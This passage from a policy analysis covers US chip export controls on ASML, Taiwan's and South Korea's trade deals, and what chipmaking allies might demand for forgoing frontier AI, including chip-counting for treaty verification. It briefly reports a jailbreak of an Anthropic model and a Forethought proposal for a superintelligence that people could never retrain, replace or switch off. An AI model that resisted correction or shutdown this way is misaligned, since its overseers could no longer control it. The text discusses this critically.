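ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, expects the restrictions to speed up Chinese competitors. Both men could be right, since China is trying to replace ASML whether or not it can buy DUV machines. The disagreement is about whether a ban would speed up Chinese toolmakers more than it slowed Chinese chipmakers. The evidence is mixed. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter. But only about 40 per cent of the advanced chips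 that China makes with DUV machines work, half the usual rate, so losing expert servicing could hurt Chinese chipmakers badly.

### What ASML could lose

Estimates usually put the service revenue at risk at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, but IO+ reports that up to $9 billion in Chinese sales could be at risk. The larger figure is close to ASML's entire business in China. ASML expects revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, according to AktienCheck's *ASML Aktie*, and about 20 per cent of that, roughly €9 billion, comes from China. The bill would still let ASML sell some older equipment there, so the loss should be smaller.

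ASML might also offer its freed delivery slots to other customers, since it cannot make enough machines to meet demand. This would help only partly, because chipmakers elsewhere are mainly short of EUV machines, and a factory that assembles DUV machines cannot easily switch to EUV.

### Dutch and European resistance

The Dutch government has opposed the bill much more openly than it opposed Biden's requests. During a visit to Beijing in November, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said his aim was "making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed" (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). His ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on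 14 and 15 December. According to Arab News, he told reporters that ASML's machines were among the few technologies that the United States and China both depended on Europe for.

The Dutch also see a contradiction in American policy. The Trump administration let Nvidia sell China H200 accelerators, which are made with EUV machines, yet it wants ASML to withhold older equipment from China.

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has a direct interest because ASML's suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf are German. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Ireland was also supportive. But France's trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, did not want to rush into a position while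 Congress was still considering the bill, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in dispute with US over ASML equipment maker*. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, agreed to keep talking but stressed that the initiative had come from Congress.

Sjoerdsma has told the Dutch parliament that Europe is considering countermeasures. The obvious candidate is the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, which could be ready about 180 days after an investigation began. If the EU opened an investigation on the day the bill became law, it could retaliate before the House deadline of 240 days but not before the Senate's of 150, unless Washington granted an extension. At least fifteen of the 27 member states would also have to find that coercion was taking place. Reports of the November meeting name only seven, including the Netherlands, that objected to the bill.

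Sjoerdsma has also said he will ask the Trump administration not to enforce the bill if it passes, according to amuse on X. The administration might be receptive, since the White House has reportedly asked Congress to limit the bill to equipment for advanced chips.

But the bill would leave a president less to bargain with. At present the Dutch could offer to stop servicing machines at a few of China's best plants in exchange for permission to keep selling to older ones, and Trump could accept if he thought the deal was good for the United States. The MATCH Act would require Dutch controls to have the same practical effect as American ones, and the House text forbids officials from using an extension to accept anything weaker. The deadline would make the American threat more believable but give the Dutch less reason to offer a compromise.

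### Pressure from Beijing

*Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that agreeing to American controls would expose the Netherlands to Chinese retaliation. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, to stop it from moving operations to China. Beijing retaliated by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which badly disrupted European and Japanese carmakers.

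American coercion has sometimes protected the Dutch government from China's anger. Dylan suggests that the American rule of October 2023 helped the Dutch because they could tell China that the United States had forced them. This excuse may work less well in future. In 2026 China adopted rules that let it punish foreign companies for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could then face American fines if it services a Chinese customer's machines and Chinese penalties if it refuses.

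### Why The Hague has not threatened an embargo

These disputes do not show what would happen if the Netherlands withheld machines from the chipmakers that supply American AI companies. The former American officials thought the Netherlands was unlikely to threaten this, but that does not mean they thought withholding the machines would be harmless.

It was improbable partly because the Dutch would have had to risk more than they were trying to protect. China provided 19 per cent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At that share, sales to China were worth about €2.2 billion in the third quarter. An effective embargo would have had to cover Taiwan and South Korea as well as the United States, and machine sales to the three came to about €6.4 billion in the same quarter. The embargo would therefore have put almost three euros at risk for every euro of Chinese business, even before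 Washington retaliated. A Dutch government might accept that risk if it had more at stake than sales to China.

The Dutch might get further by offering faster deliveries. Several American projects need ASML's machines. Elon Musk, who is planning a large chip plant in Texas, has publicly thanked ASML for speeding up its deliveries. An earlier place in the queue would be valuable to Washington, and the Netherlands would give up little by offering it. But ASML decides the order of its deliveries, and moving an American plant forward would make customers in Taiwan or South Korea wait longer.

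## What have Taiwan and South Korea obtained for their chips?

Taiwan and South Korea have both made deals with the Trump administration, so their cases show more directly than the Dutch one what Washington will give a chipmaking ally. Both deals began with American threats. In April 2025 Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). His administration was also investigating semiconductors under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which allows tariffs on national-security grounds. Taipei and Seoul were negotiating mainly over how far they could avoid such tariffs.

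### Taiwan refuses to split production

By September 2025 Taiwan faced a 20 per cent tariff, though its chips were exempt. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then proposed that the United States and Taiwan each make half the chips. He suggested that Taiwan was considering the split in exchange for "some kind of security guarantee", according to Ars Technica's *Taiwan rejects Trump's demand to shift 50% of chip manufacturing into US* (2025).

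Reports differ on what the United States wanted half of. Free Malaysia Today's *Taiwan's negotiator says will not agree to 50-50 chip production deal* (2025) describes half of all production, but Bloomberg's *Taiwan Rejects US Demand for Half of Chips* (2025) describes half of what America needs, which would have let Taiwan keep all its production for other countries. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's chief negotiator, said her team had not discussed the idea and would not agree to it. TVBS reported that Taiwan offered instead to use its experience with science parks to help build industrial clusters in America.

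The agreement of 15 January 2026 followed the Taiwanese proposal more closely than Lutnick's. It provides for industrial parks in the United States and sets no production split. The main terms are in the US Commerce Department's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*:

- Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production.
- Taiwan's government will provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees for further investment.
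- The United States will charge no more than 15 per cent in reciprocal tariffs on Taiwanese goods.
- Taiwanese companies that build chip plants in America can import a quota of chips free of Section 232 tariffs.

A second agreement followed in February. Taiwan promised to cut or remove 99 per cent of its tariff barriers and planned to buy $84.8 billion of American energy, aircraft and equipment by 2029, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

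### How the chip quota works

While a company is building an American plant, it can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the chip tariff. The quota falls to 1.5 times once the plant is finished. Suppose the plant will process 20,000 wafers a month. During construction, the company can import chips from 50,000 wafers a month. Afterwards it can import chips from 30,000 and the plant adds 20,000, so American customers can still get chips from 50,000 wafers a month without a tariff, with 60 per cent coming from Taiwan.

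This arithmetic is probably why American officials talk about moving 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain. If TSMC had 40 per cent of its capacity in the United States, its quota would be 1.5 × 40 = 60 per cent of its total capacity, enough to cover all its remaining capacity in Taiwan. An analyst at the research firm Bernstein reached the same figure, according to The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs*. In practice, TSMC would need less than 40 per cent of its capacity in the United States, because it also sells to other countries.

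Cheng has called the 40 per cent goal unrealistic. TSMC plans to have 30 per cent of its most advanced capacity in America by the early 2030s, but The Decoder notes that this equals only about a tenth of its current worldwide capacity.

Taiwan has so far had little need for the quota, because the 25 per cent chip tariff that Washington introduced in January 2026 covered few products and exempted imports for American data centres. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the United States in the first half of the year with hardly any tariff. A review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026).

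Lutnick said in September that a broader tariff was coming, but by late November Washington had not announced the rates. Taiwan's cabinet said it had secured a limit of 15 per cent on imports above the quota, according to UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*. The agreement therefore serves mostly to protect Taiwan against a future tariff. The data-centre exemption has been worth more to Taiwan so far, and Washington had good reason to grant it without being asked, because American AI companies would have paid much of the tariff.

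### What did Taiwan pay?

The investment pledge was a smaller concession than it looks. It included $165 billion that TSMC had already promised, Newsmax reported, leaving $85 billion of new money. Cheng said the total reflected companies' existing expansion plans. But some of those plans were responses to American pressure. TSMC raised its pledge from $65 billion to $165 billion in March 2025 largely because of tariff threats, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open*.

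In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its US investment, bringing the total to $265 billion for 12 chip and packaging facilities. The US Commerce Department credited the January deal in its *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). In the same announcement, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, attributed the investment to strong demand from American customers. TSMC cannot meet that demand with its present plants, so it might have built many of the new ones without a deal, though perhaps not in Arizona.

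The credit guarantees cost Taiwan's government money only if companies fail to repay their loans. If lenders used the whole $250 billion and lost 4 per cent, the government would pay $10 billion. Lutnick said the guarantees would mainly help small and medium-sized Taiwanese companies, according to Transport Topics' *Taiwan Trade Pact Pledges $500 Billion for US Chipmaking*. The strategic loss may be larger, because moving suppliers as well as TSMC's plants to America would make Taiwan easier to replace.

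### Did Taiwan get a security commitment?

Lutnick linked the deal to Taiwan's defence on the day the two sides signed it. He told CNBC that Trump was "the key to protecting their country", so the Taiwanese needed to "make him happy".

The American summaries of the January and February agreements contain no promise to defend Taiwan. The closest wording is a reference to Taiwan's "economic and national security alignment" with the United States, given as a reason for lower chip tariffs. A joint statement on the Pax Silica supply-chain group, issued later in January, concerned economic security. Washington approved a record arms sale to Taiwan in December 2025. The timing may have helped the trade talks, but neither summary mentions the sale.

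The guarantee that Lutnick suggested in September therefore disappeared along with the production split. Taiwan kept most of its industry at home and got no defence commitment in return for the part that is moving. Lutnick described American protection as dependent on one president's goodwill, and Taiwan cannot hold the next president to that. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) argues that American pressure to move chip production has also reduced Taiwanese people's trust in the United States.

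### South Korea's deal

South Korea's chips played a smaller part in its deal. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting* (November 2025) sets out $350 billion of South Korean investment, including $150 billion for shipbuilding. The agreement covering the other $200 billion does not require South Korea to provide more than $20 billion a year, so that part would take at least ten years. The United States agreed to a general tariff of 15 per cent and cut its tariff on South Korean cars to the same rate.

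The United States said it intended to give South Korea semiconductor terms "no less favorable" than those in any future deal covering at least as much chip trade. Taiwan was the obvious candidate for such a deal, so South Korea had a claim on Taiwan's terms two months before Taiwan had a deal. But the United States decides which deals meet the condition. Belgium accepted a similar weakness in 1944, when it let the buyers of its uranium decide when their promise to Belgium would apply.

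Equal terms may also be worth less to South Korea's memory makers than to TSMC. Washington is expected to offer South Korea the same kind of quota as Taiwan, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Planned U.S. chip tariffs to tie exemptions to local production*. TSMC gains something from being close to its American customers, but Samsung and SK Hynix keep costs down by making memory in very large clusters at home. To get a large quota, they would have to break up those clusters, which might raise memory prices for American buyers.

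South Korea did get written security promises. The United States reaffirmed two existing commitments, the "enduring presence" of its troops and its pledge of extended deterrence. South Korea also promised to buy $25 billion of American arms by 2030, provide $33 billion of support for American forces and raise its defence spending.

### What bought the nuclear concessions?

The nuclear terms were new. The United States approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines and agreed to work with it to find fuel. It also supported "the process that will lead to" civil uranium enrichment and spent-fuel reprocessing, subject to American law and the two countries' existing nuclear agreement. In the 1970s, the United States had forced South Korea to abandon a reprocessing plant.

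South Korea most likely got approval for the submarines in exchange for investing in American shipbuilding. The fact sheet covers the submarines in the same section as South Korean investment in American shipyards, and mentions chips only under investment and tariffs. When Trump announced his approval in October 2025, he said South Korea would build the submarine in Philadelphia, where the South Korean company Hanwha owns a shipyard. Seoul has since planned to have the submarines built in South Korea.

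The shipbuilding pledge is hard to separate from the cash because it is part of the $350 billion. But the $350 billion mainly secured lower tariffs, and Japan promised even more without getting submarines. Memory chips may have made Washington more eager to please Seoul in general, although the memory shortage was only beginning when the two presidents met. Washington also had its own reasons to approve the submarines, since they could help track North Korean vessels.

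President Lee Jae Myung called the talks an involuntary negotiation to limit losses, in which "our greatest weapon was to endure", according to The Korea Daily's *The Korea-U.S. fact sheet and what it means*.

The promises have produced little so far. Vice-ministerial talks in June 2026 covered submarines, enrichment and reprocessing, but a second round planned for July has not taken place, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea fast-tracks nuclear submarine project*. South Korea plans to start the programme in 2027 and deploy its first submarine in the late 2030s, but it does not yet know who will supply the uranium. It told the IAEA that it would make the fuel at home from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*.

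Congress may be another obstacle. South Korea wants a separate military nuclear agreement like Australia's, and Democrats, who won both chambers in November, tend to be more cautious about proliferation. Four Democratic senators had already written to Trump in January to object, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korea's nuclear submarine plan faces new hurdles*.

### Permission to run factories in China

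Samsung makes flash memory, used for long-term storage, in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi. When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it gave the two companies a one-year exemption. A year later BIS made their Chinese plants "validated end users", which let them receive approved American equipment indefinitely without a licence for each shipment.

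On 29 August 2025, four days after Lee and Trump first met in Washington, BIS announced that it would withdraw this status at the end of the year. It intended to license what the plants needed to keep running, but nothing that would expand or upgrade them. Shortly before the deadline, it approved a year's worth of equipment each for Samsung and SK Hynix. The companies avoided a separate application for every shipment, but they now have to apply again each year.

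The joint fact sheet does not mention the Chinese plants. TSMC received a similar annual licence for its Nanjing plant before Taiwan signed its own deal, so the licences were probably not a special reward for South Korea's investment. Washington can use each renewal to apply pressure, but the threat of refusal is less believable for now because refusing a licence during a memory shortage would also hurt American buyers.

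### The memory shortage made South Korea a target

The memory-chip shortage of 2026 should have strengthened South Korea's position, since American companies had few other suppliers. It did make Samsung and SK Hynix extremely profitable. In June Lee's government announced plans for a new chip cluster in the south-west, where the two companies each pledged 400 trillion won (almost $300 billion) to build a total of four plants.

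In November USTR used that expansion as a reason to propose tariffs on South Korea. It argued that tax breaks and state support for water and power were creating more memory capacity than the market needed. It also warned that concentrating production in South Korea "could become a chokepoint" if a disaster or other disruption stopped it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. takes aim at Korea's chip expansion*.

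Although memory is scarce now, USTR argues that the new plants could produce a glut when they open, even if demand stays high. That is plausible given the memory industry's history of booms and busts. But the extra supply would benefit American AI companies, while Micron would face more competition. Lee defended his policy by saying that companies could no longer compete without government help, according to The Korea Times' *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme* (2026).

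The proposed tariffs exempt chips, memory and servers from every listed country except China, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*. Washington was therefore threatening to tax South Korea's other exports over memory chips that it did not want to make more expensive. South Korea's strong position in memory chips protected its chip companies but not its other exporters.

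### The tariffs change, but the pledges remain

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA did not authorise Trump's tariffs. The 15 per cent rates that Taiwan and South Korea had bargained for lost their legal basis, but the investment continued. TSMC made its largest pledge yet in July, and in October South Korea announced plans for projects including a $22.3 billion gas-fired power plant in Texas. Both governments still had to worry about Section 232 tariffs and their own reliance on American protection.

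The administration then rebuilt its tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows retaliation against unfair foreign practices. In July it put tariffs of 10 to 12.5 per cent on goods from 60 economies, saying they had failed to keep out products made with forced labour. Taiwan's rate was 10 per cent on certain goods, but Cheng warned it was not final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026).

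The November proposals cover 14 economies and would restore the 15 per cent rate for Taiwan and South Korea. The rate could rise to 25 per cent if USTR decides that either has not kept its commitments. For Taiwan, ordinary import duties might come on top of that, according to Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026). The proposals have not taken effect, and hearings begin on 25 January 2027. If they do take effect, Washington could use the higher rate to reopen both bargains after the allies had started paying.

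### Did the chokepoint earn better terms than Japan's?

Japan agreed its deal in July 2025. It has its own chokepoints in photoresist and chipmaking equipment, but it does not make most of the world's AI processors or high-bandwidth memory. The table compares Japan with Taiwan and South Korea. Its shares of output are rough and use 2024 figures, and it leaves out Taiwan's credit guarantees.

| | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan |
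|---|---|---|---|
| Main investment pledge | $250 billion | $350 billion | $550 billion |
| Pledge as a share of one year's output | 31% | 18% | 14% |
| General tariff in the deal | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Terms for future chip tariffs | Quota tied to American plants | No worse than a comparable exporter's | No worse than other countries' |
| Tariff proposed in November 2026 | Up to 15% | Up to 15% | Up to 15% |
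| Tariff if Washington is dissatisfied | Up to 25% | Up to 25% | Up to 20% |

Taiwan and South Korea did not get a lower tariff than Japan, and they face a higher one if Washington is dissatisfied. USTR has not explained the difference. Switzerland, which has no comparable control over the supply of AI chips, has the same proposed rates as Japan.

The pledges are harder to compare. Without the $165 billion that TSMC had already promised, Taiwan's share falls from 31 per cent to about 11, below Japan's. Taiwan's companies will own the plants they build, whereas Japan and South Korea have to finance projects that the American government chooses. Once Japan has recovered its money, 90 per cent of the remaining profit goes to the American side. Taiwan most likely got these better terms because TSMC knew how to build the factories Washington wanted and could run them at a profit.

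Taiwan might also have done much worse without its chip industry. Its trade surplus with the United States reached $150.1 billion in 2025, and the administration was using such surpluses to justify tariffs. Vietnam, which also has a large surplus with the United States, faced a 20 per cent rate under the old tariffs and now faces up to 35 per cent unless it completes a trade agreement, according to Hunton's *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). The comparison is limited because Vietnam is not an American security partner and much of Taiwan's surplus itself came from selling AI hardware.

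## What could a chipmaking ally demand for forgoing frontier AI?

Taiwan and South Korea have bargained with Washington over tariffs and factories, but nobody has publicly asked either of them to forgo frontier AI. An ally that agreed to do so would depend on other countries' models, most likely American ones. It would therefore want a promise of continued access, especially since the American government showed in June 2026 how quickly it could cut that access off.

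### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American developer Anthropic had just launched Fable 5, a general-purpose model, and Mythos 5, which had the same abilities but fewer safeguards. It gave Mythos only to vetted organisations, which used it to look for weaknesses in software. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available.

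The department gave no specific reason in its letter. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. It replied that the technique had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* cites a Semafor report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access. Neither explanation involved anything American allies had done.

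Making essential parts for AI did not earn anyone an exemption from the US export controls on Mythos. Samsung and SK Hynix joined Anthropic's vetted programme on 2 June but lost access about ten days later, before they had begun using Mythos (Shin, 2026, *US export controls on Mythos*). Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, asked for an exemption and Washington refused, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*.

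Allied governments complained, and some promised to rely less on American AI. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" and said France would put more money into its own AI industry. He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment. In *AI takes centre stage at G7*, Bertuzzi (2026) reports that a European Commission spokesman challenged critics to find "a more trusted partner than Europe". In Seoul, the cybersecurity professor Lim Jong-in said South Korea should use its strength in chipmaking to secure continued access.

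At the G7 summit in France a few days after the order, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies use the models, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. They reached no agreement on it. According to Clubic, Washington would have decided who qualified and could have revoked the status on its own.

Americans got the models back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). Everyone else waited until 30 June, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce Secretary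 Howard Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). The allies were not party to these terms and gained no rights from them.

The controls lasted eighteen days and left plenty of other models available, so they did little immediate damage. But Washington restricted allied access again within three months. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. In October Britain announced that it had regained early access after lobbying Washington. Asked how long this would last, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's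 technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

### Guaranteed access to models

An ally could ask for equal treatment, with its companies and agencies allowed to use any model that American ones can, on the same terms. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes roughly this for "middle powers", including Taiwan and South Korea, and adds comparable access for their armed forces. Under such a promise, the Commerce Department could still have withdrawn an unsafe model from everybody on 12 June, but it would have broken the promise on 26 June by restoring access only for Americans.

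This would cost Washington little money, because American developers want foreign customers, but Washington would give up some control. An American official defended the September request by saying that the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing new models with partners. A fixed delay might satisfy both sides. An executive order that Trump signed in June already invites developers to give the government new models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. An ally could ask for a guaranteed place among those partners and for access to new models no more than 30 days after the government gets them.

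Enforcement is much harder. Forethought suggests that allies build data centres with American AI companies in return for guaranteed access, which would give the companies a reason to lobby for the allies. But Anthropic complied with the June order on the day it arrived, and no contract with a customer would have allowed it to refuse. If the ally held its own copy of a model's weights, Washington could not switch that copy off remotely, but it would worry about theft, and the copy would soon fall behind newer models.

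The ally could instead tie its chip supply to model access. Chatham House, the British think tank, advises countries to exchange their specialised capabilities for long-term access and to write down when either side may suspend the arrangement. An ally might reserve the right to hold back chip exports for as long as Washington held back models. But Washington can cut off a model within hours, while an interruption of high-bandwidth memory would take weeks or months to reduce the supply of accelerators. The June controls would have ended before a retaliatory halt in exports had much effect on American companies.

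Forethought has a more drastic proposal, "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access once it had built superintelligence and no longer needed their help. No president is likely to agree to that, and the threat would be dangerous even if one did.

Nuclear clients received reactor fuel, where a chipmaking ally would receive access to models. When the United States became a less reliable fuel supplier in the 1970s, European customers were already building their own enrichment plants. An ally that gave up training frontier models could not build its own supply in this way, but it could keep copies of open-weight models. The best of these are mostly Chinese, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes some as near the frontier and very cheap to obtain. They would reduce the harm if the United States cut off access to its models,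 as long as the ally was willing to run Chinese models in sensitive settings.

### Reserved computing power

A model is useful only to someone with enough accelerators to run it. An ally could therefore demand a fixed share of each year's accelerator output for data centres on its territory. It would use them, under inspection, to run models and train small ones.

Since accelerators are scarce, American companies would have to give some up. Suppose they gave up 5 per cent of the computing power they would otherwise have, while their total was tripling every year. They would reach any given total about 17 days later (log(1/0.95) ÷ log(3) years). At 10 per cent the delay would be 35 days. An American government that believed it was only months ahead of China might resent even this delay, but could tolerate it.

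Taiwan would find this promise the easiest to enforce, because finished accelerators are on the island before they are shipped. But Washington could require a licence for them, even in a Taiwanese data centre. Japan already has this problem with its national AI project, Noetra, which plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators. Brookings notes that American law will continue to apply to them. The agreement would need to exempt the reserved chips from later licence requirements, but a future president could still ignore the exemption.

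Belgium got something similar when it reserved some of its uranium for research. The United Arab Emirates has done better in the AI era by offering money and energy. It became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre venture, and Chatham House says it gained access to advanced models that way.

### A share of the revenue

Belgium also wanted more money for its ore, and today's allies could ask for a percentage of what American AI companies earn. The difficulty for Washington would be mostly political, since Congress would have to defend paying foreigners. If the money came through American tax authorities, the ally would depend on Congress to keep paying.

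An export levy would be easier to enforce because the ally would collect it before the goods left. TSMC sells about $140 billion of chips a year to North America, so a 1 per cent Taiwanese levy would raise about $1.4 billion a year. Taipei could impose one without waiting for an AI agreement, but it would risk American tariffs in response. In 1951 Belgium likewise wanted to collect its extra money through an export tax.

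Forethought prefers shares in the AI companies, which middle powers could buy once the companies list on the stock market, in return for guaranteed access. It also gives a reason to value access above revenue. AI creates wealth only in combination with factories, skilled workers and trusted suppliers, and most of those are outside the United States. If competition leaves the developers with only a small part of the gains, a percentage of their revenue will be small too. South Korea, with its large manufacturing industry, might gain more from using the models than from taking a share of the revenue. This assumes that competition keeps prices down, which an ally could not count on if one company pulled far ahead.

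### Firmer defence commitments

Protection was the main thing nuclear-era allies received, and it is what Taiwan needs most. It is also the demand Washington would find hardest to meet. A new defence treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, end the ambiguity about whether America would fight for Taiwan, and anger Beijing. If China were also meant to join the AI agreement, it would presumably refuse to sign one that promised to defend Taiwan.

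South Korea and the Netherlands already have defense treaties with the United States, so they would be asking for more specific commitments. Seoul might want a minimum number of American troops in South Korea and advance notice of any reduction. The Hague might ask for little, since the Netherlands is protected by NATO and its disputes with Washington have been about trade.

No court can enforce any of this, and a new president can order troops home, as Park Chung-hee learned in 1977. Taiwan would do better to ask for things it can keep, such as weapons delivered on a fixed schedule regardless of Washington's relations with China.

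Forethought suggests a different protection if the United States has superintelligence. Its developers would design the system to refuse to help attack or dominate the middle powers. Forethought admits that this would bind the United States only if Americans could never retrain, replace or switch off the system. Washington would have to hand lasting political power to an AI, and allies would still struggle to verify that it had done so.

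### A role in verification

An agreement that limits training has to account for AI chips, and the chipmaking states are the best place to count them. Inspectors can monitor a data centre they know about, but to detect a hidden one, they need to know how many chips exist. They can add up the chips in declared facilities and those that have been scrapped, then compare the total with the number that factories have made. A shortfall means that some chips are unaccounted for and could be in a hidden data centre.

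The three allies could provide separate counts for inspectors to check against each other:

- Taiwan can count wafers, working logic dies and finished packages.
- South Korea can count the memory stacks it ships.
- The Netherlands can say which plants have EUV machines and could therefore make advanced chips efficiently.

For example, suppose each accelerator uses six memory stacks and Taiwan reports packaging one million accelerators, which should have taken six million stacks. If South Korean records show deliveries of 6.6 million, inspectors need to account for the other 600,000, enough for 100,000 accelerators. Workers may have spoiled some during packaging, and others may be in storage, but the plant's records should show both.

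Washington could get some of this information from Nvidia, which has records of how many chips it has ordered, but those records would not include chips that a foundry made for someone else. American officials would need the host government's cooperation to inspect the foundry itself.

Scher and colleagues, whose MIRI draft sets out the training limits, rely on this concentrated supply chain to track new chips. They would track chips that owners already have through intelligence agencies, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. The allies would be less important for tracking existing chips, although old sales records could help. The allies could not count chips from Chinese plants, so China would have to admit inspectors as well.

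Washington would give up very little by granting the role, and could not easily take it away without losing the data. The ally would still have a conflict of interest, since its government would be checking its own most valuable exporters. China would also be reluctant to trust figures that came only from American allies. Joint teams of national and international inspectors could reduce both problems while protecting TSMC's trade secrets, much as the Euratom arrangement protected West German industry.

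### Votes in the governing body

A state that supplies much of the evidence has a good argument for having a say in what happens next. In the MIRI draft, an Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its initial members. Scher and colleagues expect that other states with "specific leverage over AI development" may join, but they want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly.

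South Korea and the Netherlands would have a strong claim to seats on this basis. Taiwan's claim would be even stronger, but China would have a vote on it. Taiwan might have to settle for a place in the technical body that runs inspections, perhaps under a three-way arrangement like the one it has with the IAEA and the United States.

Giving an ally a seat on the council could weaken or strengthen Washington's position, depending on the voting rule. If every decision must be unanimous, each new member gets a veto over the training limits. Under majority voting, another ally might help Washington outvote Beijing, which gives Beijing a reason to object. A veto only over the council's limits on chip output and equipment sales would be easier to grant, and the chipmaking states could ask for it because their own industries would bear the cost of those limits.

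A chipmaking ally that asks for a seat in decisions about frontier AI should check what the seat would let it block, because West Germany's seat on NATO's Nuclear Planning Group gave it no power to block anything.

Proposals for a partnership of democracies leave China out, which would remove the obstacle to Taiwan's joining, but they tend to put Washington alone in charge. At the G7 lunch in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nothing binding came of it. The trusted-partner scheme would have given allies access but no vote.

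Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, has 24 signatories, including South Korea and the European Union. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter that Reuters obtained in August, which warned that members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The department may never have sent the letter, but if its warning became policy, allies might struggle to set up even a modest AI body of their own. The MIRI draft would at least create a council for them to join, though they would have to persuade two superpowers to admit them.

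### The price of abstaining and the price of supplying

A chipmaking ally would be bargaining with a promise to abstain from large training runs, and perhaps a separate promise to keep supplying American companies. The value of the first promise depends on whether the ally would otherwise train models that worried the US government.

South Korea has the most to give up. Its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project pays competing groups of companies to build national models. According to Brookings, the research group Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models. The Korean science ministry counted eight for 2025, compared with 59 for the United States and 35 for China. Brookings does not consider the Korean models equal to the best American and Chinese ones, and Lim thinks it would be extremely difficult for them to replace the leaders. The cut-off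 still helped the programme's supporters. Sung Kim, who runs the Korean developer Upstage, told reporters that AI had become "a strategic national asset", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic curbs make the case for sovereign AI, Upstage chief says*.

Taiwan and the Netherlands have smaller public projects. Taiwan's TAIDE programme, begun in 2023, has mostly adapted foreign open-weight models to traditional Chinese. The Dutch government is paying research institutes to build GPT-NL, a national language model. The Dutch company ASML made a larger private investment in 2025, when it put €1.3 billion into the French developer Mistral, but a Dutch promise to forgo frontier AI would not stop Mistral from training models in France.

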